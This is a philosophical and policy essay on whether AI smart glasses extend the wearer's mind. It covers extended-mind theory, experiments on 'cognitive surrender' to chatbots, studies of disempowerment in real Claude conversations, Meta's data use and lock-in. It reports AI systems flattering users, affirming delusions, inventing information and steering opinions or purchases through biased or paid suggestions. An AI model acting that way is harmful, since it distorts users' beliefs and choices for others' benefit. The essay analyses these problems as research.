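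Recording information is not enough to meet the condition of past endorsement. Otto writes down only what he takes to be true, but glasses that record continuously store everything people say within earshot, including a colleague's claim that the wearer thought was nonsense. If storage were enough for belief, she would count as believing that claim. Ren and Lu's glasses are closer to Otto's notebook because they save a detail only when the wearer looks at it and taps her ring.

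A generated opinion about a contract can't meet this condition, because it didn't exist before the wearer asked for it, whereas Otto believed the address before he looked it up. If she believes the opinion afterward, that belief is in her head, just as it would be if she had asked a lawyer. The best argument for counting generated answers as part of the wearer's mind is the Tetris argument, which concerns thinking as it happens and doesn't require a stored belief.

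In practice, records and generated answers overlap. *ChatGPT, extended* describes Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about the extended mind by first retrieving passages from Clark's works, and asks whether the chatbot might itself be an extended system. Glasses with a searchable memory work similarly. The wearer hears only the model's version of the transcript, so she can get a wrong date even when the transcript is correct. An assistant that played back the colleague's own words would be much more like a notebook.

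### The trouble with automatic trust

A device has a stronger claim to be part of its user's mind if the user accepts its information automatically, but this is dangerous when the device can be wrong. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, while large language models often give wrong answers in confident language. Someone who uses such a model well checks its output, so by the 1998 conditions the model is not part of her mind but is, in their phrase, "consulted, not extended". By the same conditions, a careless user who accepts all of the model's output has a better claim to an extended mind.

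Margondai and colleagues rely mostly on studies of models from 2023 to 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so trusting them is less risky, but checking them also feels more like a waste of time.

A device's errors don't by themselves rule it out as part of its user's mind, since brains store wrong addresses too. Clark and Chalmers describe Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. He walks to the wrong street, and they say he believes the museum is there. This has an uncomfortable consequence for the wearer whose glasses turned "the fifteenth" into "the sixteenth". If the glasses are part of her mind, the transcription error is her own false belief even before she asks them about it.

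She could avoid the worst of this by trusting the glasses for some things and not for others. Clark and Chalmers allow for that when they suggest that a regular customer's beliefs about his favorite meals might be stored partly in his waiter, whom he presumably wouldn't trust on unrelated subjects. In a later summary of the conditions, Clark requires people to accept the information more or less automatically and to trust it about as much as a clear memory. A record of where she parked could easily meet that standard. The standard for an opinion about a contract is much less clear, because she has no memory to compare it with.

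According to some theories, knowledge comes from a thinker's own skill. In *What 'Extended Me' knows*, Clark finds a "fundamental tension" in using these theories to explain what people know through their tools.

He is nevertheless optimistic about AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that humans by nature build "hybrid thinking systems" out of brains and other resources, and that recognizing this should change how people think about AI's threats as well as its promises. He says in an interview quoted by Downes that he expects people to get used to extending their minds with "more personalized A.I." as long as the outside information is properly integrated with what they already know.

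The 2025 paper also recommends precautions, which Clark calls "extended cognitive hygiene", according to *Doom Researching* (2026). These are habits of critical thinking that keep people's own thinking from getting worse when they hand work to AI. People should be as choosy about what they let AI do for them as they are about what they let into their heads. *Doom Researching* adds that a scientist keeps her own judgment when she has AI convert a unit, but not when she has it decide which questions matter and what to conclude.

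Otto manages both hygiene and automatic endorsement, which seem to conflict, by being careful when he writes in his notebook and trusting it when he reads. A wearer could similarly spend five minutes each evening correcting the day's record and then rely on it. Generated answers, however, have no writing stage at which she can be careful. She can test the assistant on questions she knows the answers to, but she learns only how reliable it has been so far, and the company may replace the model next week.

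*Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, proposes a different remedy, which is to let users see what the AI is attending to. Otherwise, it argues, they keep only "nominal control" while the AI shapes how they see the situation. For the deadline, that could mean showing the transcript line that the date came from. This would help, although a wearer who stops to read the line is consulting the device again.

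### What the pencil thought

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the whole approach in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, which opens with a joke: why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician.

Adams and Aizawa argue that Clark wrongly moves from the claim that an object is coupled to a thinker, meaning that the two interact closely, to the claim that the object is part of the thinker's thinking. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle, but they aren't part of it. A rock wouldn't become part of someone's memory just because she always carried it, used it often and trusted it completely.

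Adams and Aizawa think that whether an object can be part of a mind depends on what goes on inside it. They propose that thinking requires "non-derived" content, meaning states that have their meaning without anyone agreeing on it. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because of a convention among English speakers, while a thought about a tree needs no convention. They also think that brains and tools process information so differently that no single science of thinking could cover both.

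Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that nobody believes a pencil thinks. A single nerve cell in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, but it is still part of a system that does. He argues that an object is part of a thinking system, rather than something the system uses, when the coupling between them meets the conditions of trust and access. To answer the objection about conventional meaning, he imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen, which they can read later. The stored words have their meaning by convention, as the words in Otto's notebook do, yet most people would call this memory.

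Clark's Martian example answers the point about conventions well, and his nerve cell example rebuts the joke. But his reply depends heavily on the conditions, and AI-generated answers meet those badly. Someone can therefore accept everything Clark says here and still doubt that an AI's opinion of a contract is part of the wearer's thinking.

Part of Adams and Aizawa's case is out of date. To show how differently brains and gadgets work, they observed that brains can handle language and recognize faces in varied conditions, whereas phones, cameras and DVD players could not. AI glasses can now do both. Adams and Aizawa could correctly answer that the glasses do these things in a different way from brains, but they can no longer cite a difference in ability as evidence.

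*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains that some later defenders of the thesis think a tool needn't work like a brain, and can extend thinking by adding something the brain lacks. One of its examples is a company of actors who used props, diagrams of the plot and their positions on stage to remember a huge number of roles.

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) goes further than Clark and argues that AI running in the background of daily life could become part of a user's mind. It sets three tests: user and system adapt to each other, the system does the same job as the mental function, and each affects what the other does. Automatic trust isn't one of the tests. The paper says the evidence so far shows only that the preconditions are in place, and it makes predictions that long-term studies could disprove.

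The two sides are closer on today's smart glasses than their tone suggests, since neither position implies that the glasses are now part of anyone's mind. Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could extend into a device, and deny only that any has. Clark says he and Chalmers claimed only that it would happen in circumstances that are fairly easy to imagine.

### Extended or "midtended"

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think "extended" is the wrong word for generative AI. Early arguments for the extended mind thesis relied on memory aids, which are useful because they stay as their owner left them. Later work looked at more active materials, such as clay, which resists a potter's hands and so helps to shape the pot. Clay has no plan, but with generative AI, they write, it is as if the clay had begun to shape itself by anticipating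 the potter's movements, using the whole history of pottery and everything that potter had made before.

They describe a speaker at a conference who calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker finishes the sentence with it, feeling that it's what he meant all along. When an AI supplies the word, they call the result midtended cognition, from "intended" and "extended". Midtention involves a person, a generative system and a product, such as a sentence. It occurs when the system's contributions become part of the person's intentional making of the product, and the person still feels like its author.

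It matters how finely the user's work and the device's are interwoven. Asking a chatbot for an essay is closer to a conversation than to midtention, because each side produces a whole piece of work. Midtention happens word by word or stroke by stroke. A wearer who asks her glasses for a deadline and hears a date is therefore having a conversation with them. Memoro, a headset that can supply a missing word when its wearer presses a button in mid-sentence, comes much closer to midtention.

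Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that the AI isn't a partner in the way a colleague is, because it isn't an autonomous agent with purposes of its own. Its output has a purposeful structure because people with purposes wrote the material it learned from and companies trained it to meet human expectations. People can't negotiate with it as they would with a colleague.

They use an example with AI glasses to show what could go wrong. A diner is ordering fish on a hot day and hesitates over the wine. "A fresh white wine, like..." he begins, and a voice from his glasses whispers "Txakoli Generative". He has had it before, it suits the meal, and he might have picked it himself if he had noticed it on the list. He leaves feeling that he chose the wine, but the glasses suggested it over two equally suitable wines because their makers hadn't paid for the recommendation.

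The wine example shows a gap in the 1998 conditions. The whisper is immediate and effortless, and he accepts it without a thought, so it does well on access and automatic endorsement. Otto's notebook can do well on both too, but it doesn't raise the same worry because Otto wrote it. Past endorsement, the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure about, separates the notebook from the whisper, so it seems to be the condition to keep for generative AI.

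### If the thesis is true

If some future pair of glasses met the conditions, the reply to worries about dependence would be right about its wearers, but it wouldn't discredit the experiments in which people lost their AI. Liu and colleagues gave people an AI sidebar for a dozen fraction problems. It was no more permanent than a guidebook consulted once, which Clark and Chalmers say would hardly count as holding someone's beliefs. The Polish doctors used their software for longer, but they were supposed to judge each mark on the screen for themselves. The reply applies to people who have relied on a device for years, and nobody has tested them.

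For those people, counting the device as part of the mind changes the description of the loss more than its size. A dead battery is still a problem if the device is part of the wearer's mind. Clark and Chalmers themselves say that the abilities people carry in their brains and bodies are "of interest in [their] own right". The formula for the Cost premise therefore needs the same numbers whether *l* measures a weakness in the wearer or the absence of part of her mind.

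Clark and Chalmers suggest that if objects can be part of a person's mind, interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Tearing up Otto's notebook would then be closer to injuring him than to damaging his property. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what this idea implies for a legal right to mental integrity, which would cover much more if minds include notebooks. A device running out of battery needn't count as an injury, since that is like falling asleep, but deliberately wiping the records of someone with dementia might.

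Much of this holds even if the thesis is false. Taking away a blind man's cane is a serious wrong whether or not the cane is part of his body. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) similarly argues that even if the AI people rely on to reason only supports their thinking from outside, anyone who disrupts it owes a justification in proportion to what they cut off. An examiner has a good justification for collecting everyone's glasses for two hours.

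The best candidate for a part of the wearer's mind is the store of records, together with the software that searches it, rather than the glasses. If she breaks her glasses, her records are still on the company's servers and she can reach them from her phone. If the company deletes her account, she loses the records even though her glasses still work. This makes it harder to use the thesis to support the Worn form premise.

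She would also have a stronger claim to control that store than a customer usually has over a service. Otto can read every page of his notebook, cross out a mistake and stop a stranger from writing in it. A wearer with an extended mind could reasonably demand the same, along with the right to take her records to another company. Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, wants social and economic policy to reflect an extended view of the mind, and discusses who should own and control the devices involved. The thesis would make it harder to treat a supplier's control over the store as a detail in the terms of service.

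None of this supports Zuckerberg's claim about people who go without glasses. Otto would be worse off if he lost his notebook, but Inga never had one, and her mind isn't missing anything. Similarly, someone who has thought with glasses for ten years might lose part of her mind when she loses them, while a colleague who never owned a pair still has all of his. He may be slower at some tasks, like a Tetris player who rotates the shapes in her head instead of on the screen. Whether that puts him at a disadvantage depends on whom he is competing against, which falls under the Competition premise.

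## Who does the thinking and who controls the device

The formula for the Cost premise measures only how well people perform. By that standard, the diner whose glasses gave him the name of a wine lost nothing, because the wine suited his meal. But he may have lost some agency, meaning control over his own thinking and choices.

Agency here means being able to judge for oneself, pursue one's own goals, and refuse a tool or stop using it. A person can perform better while losing any of these abilities.

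- Judging for oneself: An insurance assessor approves or rejects claims exactly as her glasses advise. She makes half as many mistakes as before, but when a customer asks why she rejected his claim, she can only read out what the glasses told her.
- Pursuing one's own goals: A student wants to write about her grandmother's village. Her assistant keeps suggesting a topic that examiners like better, she drifts into it, and she gets a higher mark for an essay she never meant to write.
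- Refusing or leaving: A courier's glasses hold five years of his notes on gates, dogs and broken doorbells, and he delivers 20 more parcels a day than he used to. When the maker doubles the subscription he pays, because he can't take the notes to another company.

Some of these losses may be worth accepting. The student may decide she cares more about the mark than the village, and most patients sensibly follow their doctor's advice without checking it.

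### How readily people take an AI's answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. They looked for surrender in three experiments, in which 1,372 people made a total of 9,593 attempts at puzzles.

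Everyone got seven short puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People with AI had a chatbot based on GPT-4o next to the question, which they could use or ignore. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on randomly chosen puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer on the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

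In the first experiment, 359 people did the puzzles in a laboratory. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The 80% figure probably overstates how much people surrendered, because many would have reached the same wrong answer alone. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents and then got the same answer from the chatbot counts as having followed it. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, because it comes from a comparison with people who had no chatbot.

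The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

People who did well on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who enjoy hard thinking were less likely to open the chatbot. People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. But the researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected that trust.

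In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which cut their unaided score from 47% to 33%. Under that limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice still solved 71% of puzzles when it was right, but only 12% when it was wrong. Much of the case for glasses is about moments when the wearer is in a hurry. A correct answer could help her a lot then, but she would have little time to notice if it was wrong.

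The third experiment tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people who got neither money nor feedback. The money and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles without AI. They scored 64% on a puzzle they had to do alone, compared with 42% for the other group. When the chatbot was wrong, their score fell to 46% and the other group's fell to 31%. Wrong answers therefore lowered the rewarded group's score by at least as many points, although the solo scores are rough because each person did only one such puzzle.

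Wearers would rarely get feedback this good. Someone who asks her glasses for a deadline and gets the wrong date finds out only when she misses the deadline.

### When surrender makes sense

These results can show how accurate an AI has to be before access to it helps. Let *q* be the share of questions it gets right. If people follow it as readily at other error rates as they did in the experiment, access raises their average score when

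25 × *q* > 15 × (1 − *q*).

That gives *q* > 15/40, or 37.5% (about 36% with the unrounded scores). Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time, so people in the first experiment scored higher with it than without it, at about 51% compared with 46%, despite the mistakes they copied.

| How often the AI is right | Score alone | Score with AI, used as in the experiment | Score from copying every answer |
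|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46% | 41% | 25% |
| 50% | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| 75% | 46% | 61% | 75% |
| 95% | 46% | 69% | 95% |

The assumption behind the third column is doubtful when the assistant is very inaccurate or very accurate. People would probably stop using an assistant that was usually wrong, and they would check even less with one that was nearly always right.

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and the table supports a stronger claim on accuracy alone. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people who used it as these participants did would be surrendering too little, because they would score 69% when they could have scored 95% by copying every answer. Today's models would rarely miss a puzzle like the bat and ball, and GPT-4o gave wrong answers in the study because the researchers told it to. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on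 "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right.

But an average score counts every mistake equally. If a mistake caused by the AI does ten times as much harm as an extra correct answer does good, the AI has to be right 86% of the time for the good to equal the harm. A mistake about the dose of a medicine could easily be that harmful.

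It also leaves out whether people know when to stop trusting the AI. In the same interview, Shaw worries that people will learn to trust AI on tasks such as programming, where it does well and they can see the results, and then rely on it for mental health advice, where its accuracy may be very different. The extra confidence he and Nave measured would make that difference harder to notice.

Mistakes that everyone shares are also worse than mistakes that differ from person to person. If a thousand insurance assessors judge for themselves and one wrongly rejects a claim, the customer has a fair chance with another. If they all follow the same model, the customer will get the same wrong answer everywhere, even though the assessors make fewer mistakes in total.

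Finally, users can't tell from a device's accuracy whose interests its mistakes serve. Shaw and Nave's participants didn't know that the researchers had decided in advance when the chatbot would mislead them. The researchers did this to test a theory, but a company could do the same to sell wine.

### Suggestions that change people's minds

Many questions, such as what to value or how to vote, have no correct answer to copy. In answering them, an AI can change what people want without making a factual mistake.

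For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward.

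More recent experiments, with over 2,500 people, covered more political questions, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people wrote short essays, some with a biased AI that offered to finish their sentences. Someone who typed "In my view" might see a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. This held even for people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those with AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did little to protect them.

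*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. People who write with AI stop searching their own memories for ideas and start evaluating and developing the ideas on the screen. They still feel busy and critical, but they are choosing among the AI's ideas. Rejecting every suggestion may not have helped because the writer had already spent her time thinking about the AI's arguments instead of finding her own.

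People change their minds whenever they hear a good argument, so a change of mind isn't in itself a loss of agency. A half-point shift in opinion after one essay may also fade within a week. The problem is that most of these people didn't notice the help was one-sided, so they had no reason to discount it as they would a salesman's advice.

Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on both sets of experiments, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some support for this habit. People in that experiment decided whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad before seeing the AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their minds about 33% of the time. Shaw and Nave's participants followed the chatbot far more often,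 but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and a third is still a lot given that the AI was biased.

### What happens in real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the topics people write about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied what people choose to bring to an AI, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read and classify the conversations. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

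On one definition, someone is "disempowered" in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered, as long as he still gets where he wants to go.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values. The most common severe problem was an AI that confirmed delusions or made up information, which could distort a person's beliefs. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgments or personal decisions were rarer. The researchers calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, the first problem alone would appear in about 76,000.

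They also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because few people come back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice.

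The potential for disempowerment varied widely by topic. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or society. In software development, the kind of work where AI helps most, the figure was below 1%, and these conversations made up around 40% of the total.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with this potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but not when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its assistant only to please users in the moment could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that its scores did little to encourage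 or discourage such answers.

These figures describe typed conversations with one company's assistant, and the AI classifiers make mistakes. Some of Claude's users asked for complete scripts for their romantic messages, with instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. That wait gave them time to reconsider, but glasses could supply the next line during a date, when there is little time to do so.

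### What the glasses know and when they speak

A chatbot works from what people type. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that glasses can observe the wearer as well as her surroundings, because motion sensors in the frame give clues to what she is doing and where her attention is. The glasses might detect that she slowed down outside a shoe shop, even if she would never have mentioned it to an assistant.

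Proactive assistance also lets the device time its suggestions. A suggestion to order a pizza has little effect after dinner, but it may work very well when the wearer has just opened an empty fridge at half past six. Useful reminders depend on the same timing, so a company can't easily build glasses that offer well-timed help without also making them capable of well-timed selling. Yuan and colleagues list other risks of proactive help, including revealing something private or acting on a wrong guess about what the wearer wants.

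The company behind the glasses may also remember the wearer's life better than she does. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that this gives the company a distinct kind of power. When two friends fall out, both forget most of what they said, which makes it easier to forgive and to change, but a company that keeps everything can bring up whichever episodes suit it. This differs from ordinary secrecy because the wearer was present for the events and lacks only the record to prove what happened.

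In one of Dorri and Zwick's examples, a customer disputes a refused loan. The provider quotes from old conversations with its AI, and the customer has no record of her own. In another, a financial assistant reminds its user that he regretted his impulsive shopping last January. The reminder is helpful, but he has to accept the assistant's version of what he said. Dorri and Zwick expect the imbalance to matter most in long relationships that cover many parts of life, and wearing AI glasses all day would create that kind of relationship. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often companies use this power.

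Glasses can also correct an imbalance in who has a record of a conversation. Banks already record their phone calls, and a customer whose glasses kept a transcript would be better prepared for a dispute than she is today. But she would also be more vulnerable to the company that stores the transcript.

### What Meta does with the data

According to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company stores recordings and transcripts of what wearers say to the assistant, and any background sound, for up to a year by default. Meta uses them to improve its products and train its speech technology, and human reviewers listen to some of the recordings with the pitch altered. Meta also keeps recordings made when the glasses activate by accident, but deletes them within 90 days of detecting the mistake. Wearers can delete recordings themselves in the app. Owners of an older model, Ray-Ban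 Stories, could turn storage off, but the notice mentions no such option for the AI glasses.

In September 2026, Meta agreed to stop training its AI on visual data from the glasses for owners who opt out (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). The same setting affects whether workers can review an owner's photos and videos (Bell, 2026, *How to stop Meta training its AI models*). Parvez (2026, *4 Ray-Ban Meta privacy settings you should change before wearing them*) advises owners to turn off cloud storage as well.

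Advertising is harder to avoid. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's interactions with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see. Fortune (2025) reported that these interactions include what people say through the glasses' microphones, and MediaPost's *Meta To Sell Targeted Ads Based On User Interactions With Chatbot* reports that they also include pictures and videos the assistant analyzes. UploadVR's *Meta AI Data Will Be Used For Targeted Advertising From December* says advertisers don't see the interactions themselves. The marketing blog WERSM says the change does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

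| Data from the glasses | What Meta does by default | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings | Stores them for up to a year and trains on them | Delete them |
| Photos and videos | Uses visual data to train AI | Opt out |
| Conversations with the assistant | Uses them to choose ads in most countries | Adjust which ads appear, but not opt out |

So Meta can already use a wearer's question about hotels to show her hotel ads on Instagram. None of these sources reports Meta going further and having the glasses tell her to choose a hotel because somebody paid for the recommendation. But Meta already makes money from knowing what she asks, so it would be tempted to do this.

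People who don't own the glasses can still appear in these records. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. Bystanders also complain about strangers filming them.

European law may soon protect wearers less. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that member states are backing changes to the EU's data protection rules that would make it easier to train AI on recordings from smart glasses. The changes would remove people's unconditional right to object and explicitly accept a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training. Meanwhile, five countries, including France and Germany, have asked for a common European position on the glasses because of the risks they pose.

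### How hard it is to leave

An owner who dislikes these terms can stop using the glasses, but the longer she has relied on them, the harder it is to stop, an effect economists call lock-in.

Suppose the courier pays $20 a month for his glasses and a rival offers an equally good pair for the same price. If he switched, he would lose his notes and work more slowly for a while, which would cost him $480 in earnings. Over two years, that comes to $20 a month, so his current supplier can charge him up to $40 a month before switching would save him money. If he could move his notes to the rival for $24 worth of trouble, the supplier could charge only $1 a month more than the rival. Lock-in also makes him put up with more ads or a worse assistant.

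Meta lets owners download their stored transcripts and some related data, such as the general category of each request. This helps, but a list of requests can't serve as a memory by itself. Another company's software would have to interpret it, and anything older than a year may be gone.

Subscriptions can make it even harder for people to leave when they bundle something the owner needs with something she doesn't. For example, someone who gets Meta's hearing feature through a subscription would presumably lose her hearing aid if she canceled the rest of the package.

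Sometimes the product changes without changing owners. If a new model is chattier or flatters more, the courier can't keep the old one, and he may not realize what has changed. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated and found that signs of disempowerment rose during 2025, most sharply around the time Anthropic released new models. They couldn't tell whether the models were responsible, because the people giving ratings and the topics they discussed may have changed too, and a single wearer has much less evidence than they did.

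A few people may find it hard to leave for more personal reasons, even when they have rival products to choose from. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and who became distressed at the thought of reaching their message limit.

### Does personal AI spread power?

Zuckerberg's reply to worries about control is that AI will be safer if many people have it, with "the right checks and balances", than if only a few control it. He made this argument at Connect in September 2026, Huamani and Ortutay report. On this view, a billion people with their own AI are much freer than they would be if they depended on a central system that does all the work.

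He is partly right. A tenant who can use her glasses to understand a lease is in a stronger position against a landlord with a lawyer, and it makes little difference to her that Meta made them. If the alternative is that only governments and large companies have powerful AI, she is better off with Meta's glasses.

But spreading the use of a technology doesn't necessarily spread control over it. One sign of who has control is who sets the defaults, the settings that apply unless someone changes them. Meta decides how long to keep recordings from its glasses, whether to train on them and whether conversations influence ads. Owners can change some of these settings. In the week of Zuckerberg's speech, Meta gave them the right to opt out of visual training, but it can presumably withdraw that right.

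Wide distribution can even concentrate influence. A million people who ask their friends about a ballot measure will hear advice that leans in many directions, but if they all ask the same slightly biased assistant, it will push them all the same way. Naaman said of his experiments that to change the result of an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

Zuckerberg's argument would be much stronger if people could choose among many assistants, adjust them and leave without losing anything. He mentioned checks and balances, but a check on Meta has to come from outside the company.

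### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to let wearers decide when the glasses may speak. A wearer could allow reminders about appointments but no suggestions about purchases, or ask the device to stay silent until she has given her own opinion. This would protect her judgment and spare her interruptions. Shaw and Nave also recommend modes that people can adjust to the amount of help they want. But people don't always choose what is good for them, as the thumbs-up ratings suggest. The default would also matter a lot, since a busy owner may never open the settings. Making no commercial suggestions unless the wearer asks for them would be a default that protects her too.

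Letting wearers move their memories to another company would deal with lock-in directly, as the courier's arithmetic shows. Dorri and Zwick want both sides to have equal access to the records, which would also help the customer with the disputed loan. But if a wearer moves five years of memories, both companies will have a copy unless the first has to delete its own. Those memories will also include things other people said. Dorri and Zwick also propose systems designed to forget, which would reduce that risk but conflict with the reason for buying a memory aid. A sensible compromise would let the wearer decide what to keep and have the company delete the rest.

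Processing the data on the glasses would keep the recordings away from the company. For now, this works only for small tasks, because glasses still can't run large models, according to Yuan and colleagues. A phone or home computer could do more. If the whole model ran on the owner's equipment, the company also couldn't replace it without her consent. But local processing wouldn't remove the opinions and preferences built into a model, such as a tendency to recommend a certain brand of wine.

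It also matters whose interests the assistant serves. The law requires trustees, and in many matters lawyers, to put their clients' interests ahead of their own, because clients can't easily check their work. Sharma and colleagues draw a comparison with doctors, who control both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The medical profession therefore trains doctors to respect the patient's wishes. A duty of loyalty for AI assistants would forbid a company to recommend a wine because someone had paid for the recommendation, even if the diner was happy to accept it. It would protect people who never change a setting and those who can't afford to leave the service.

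Such a duty would be harder to enforce for an assistant than for a lawyer. A client can sue over a lawyer's one bad decision, but a slight bias in an assistant may show up only across thousands of conversations, so someone outside the company would have to be able to test the model. Courts would also have to decide what loyalty means when a user wants praise but would be better off with criticism. The duty would be expensive for any company that funds its assistant with advertising, because the company would have to prove that the ads never affect the advice.
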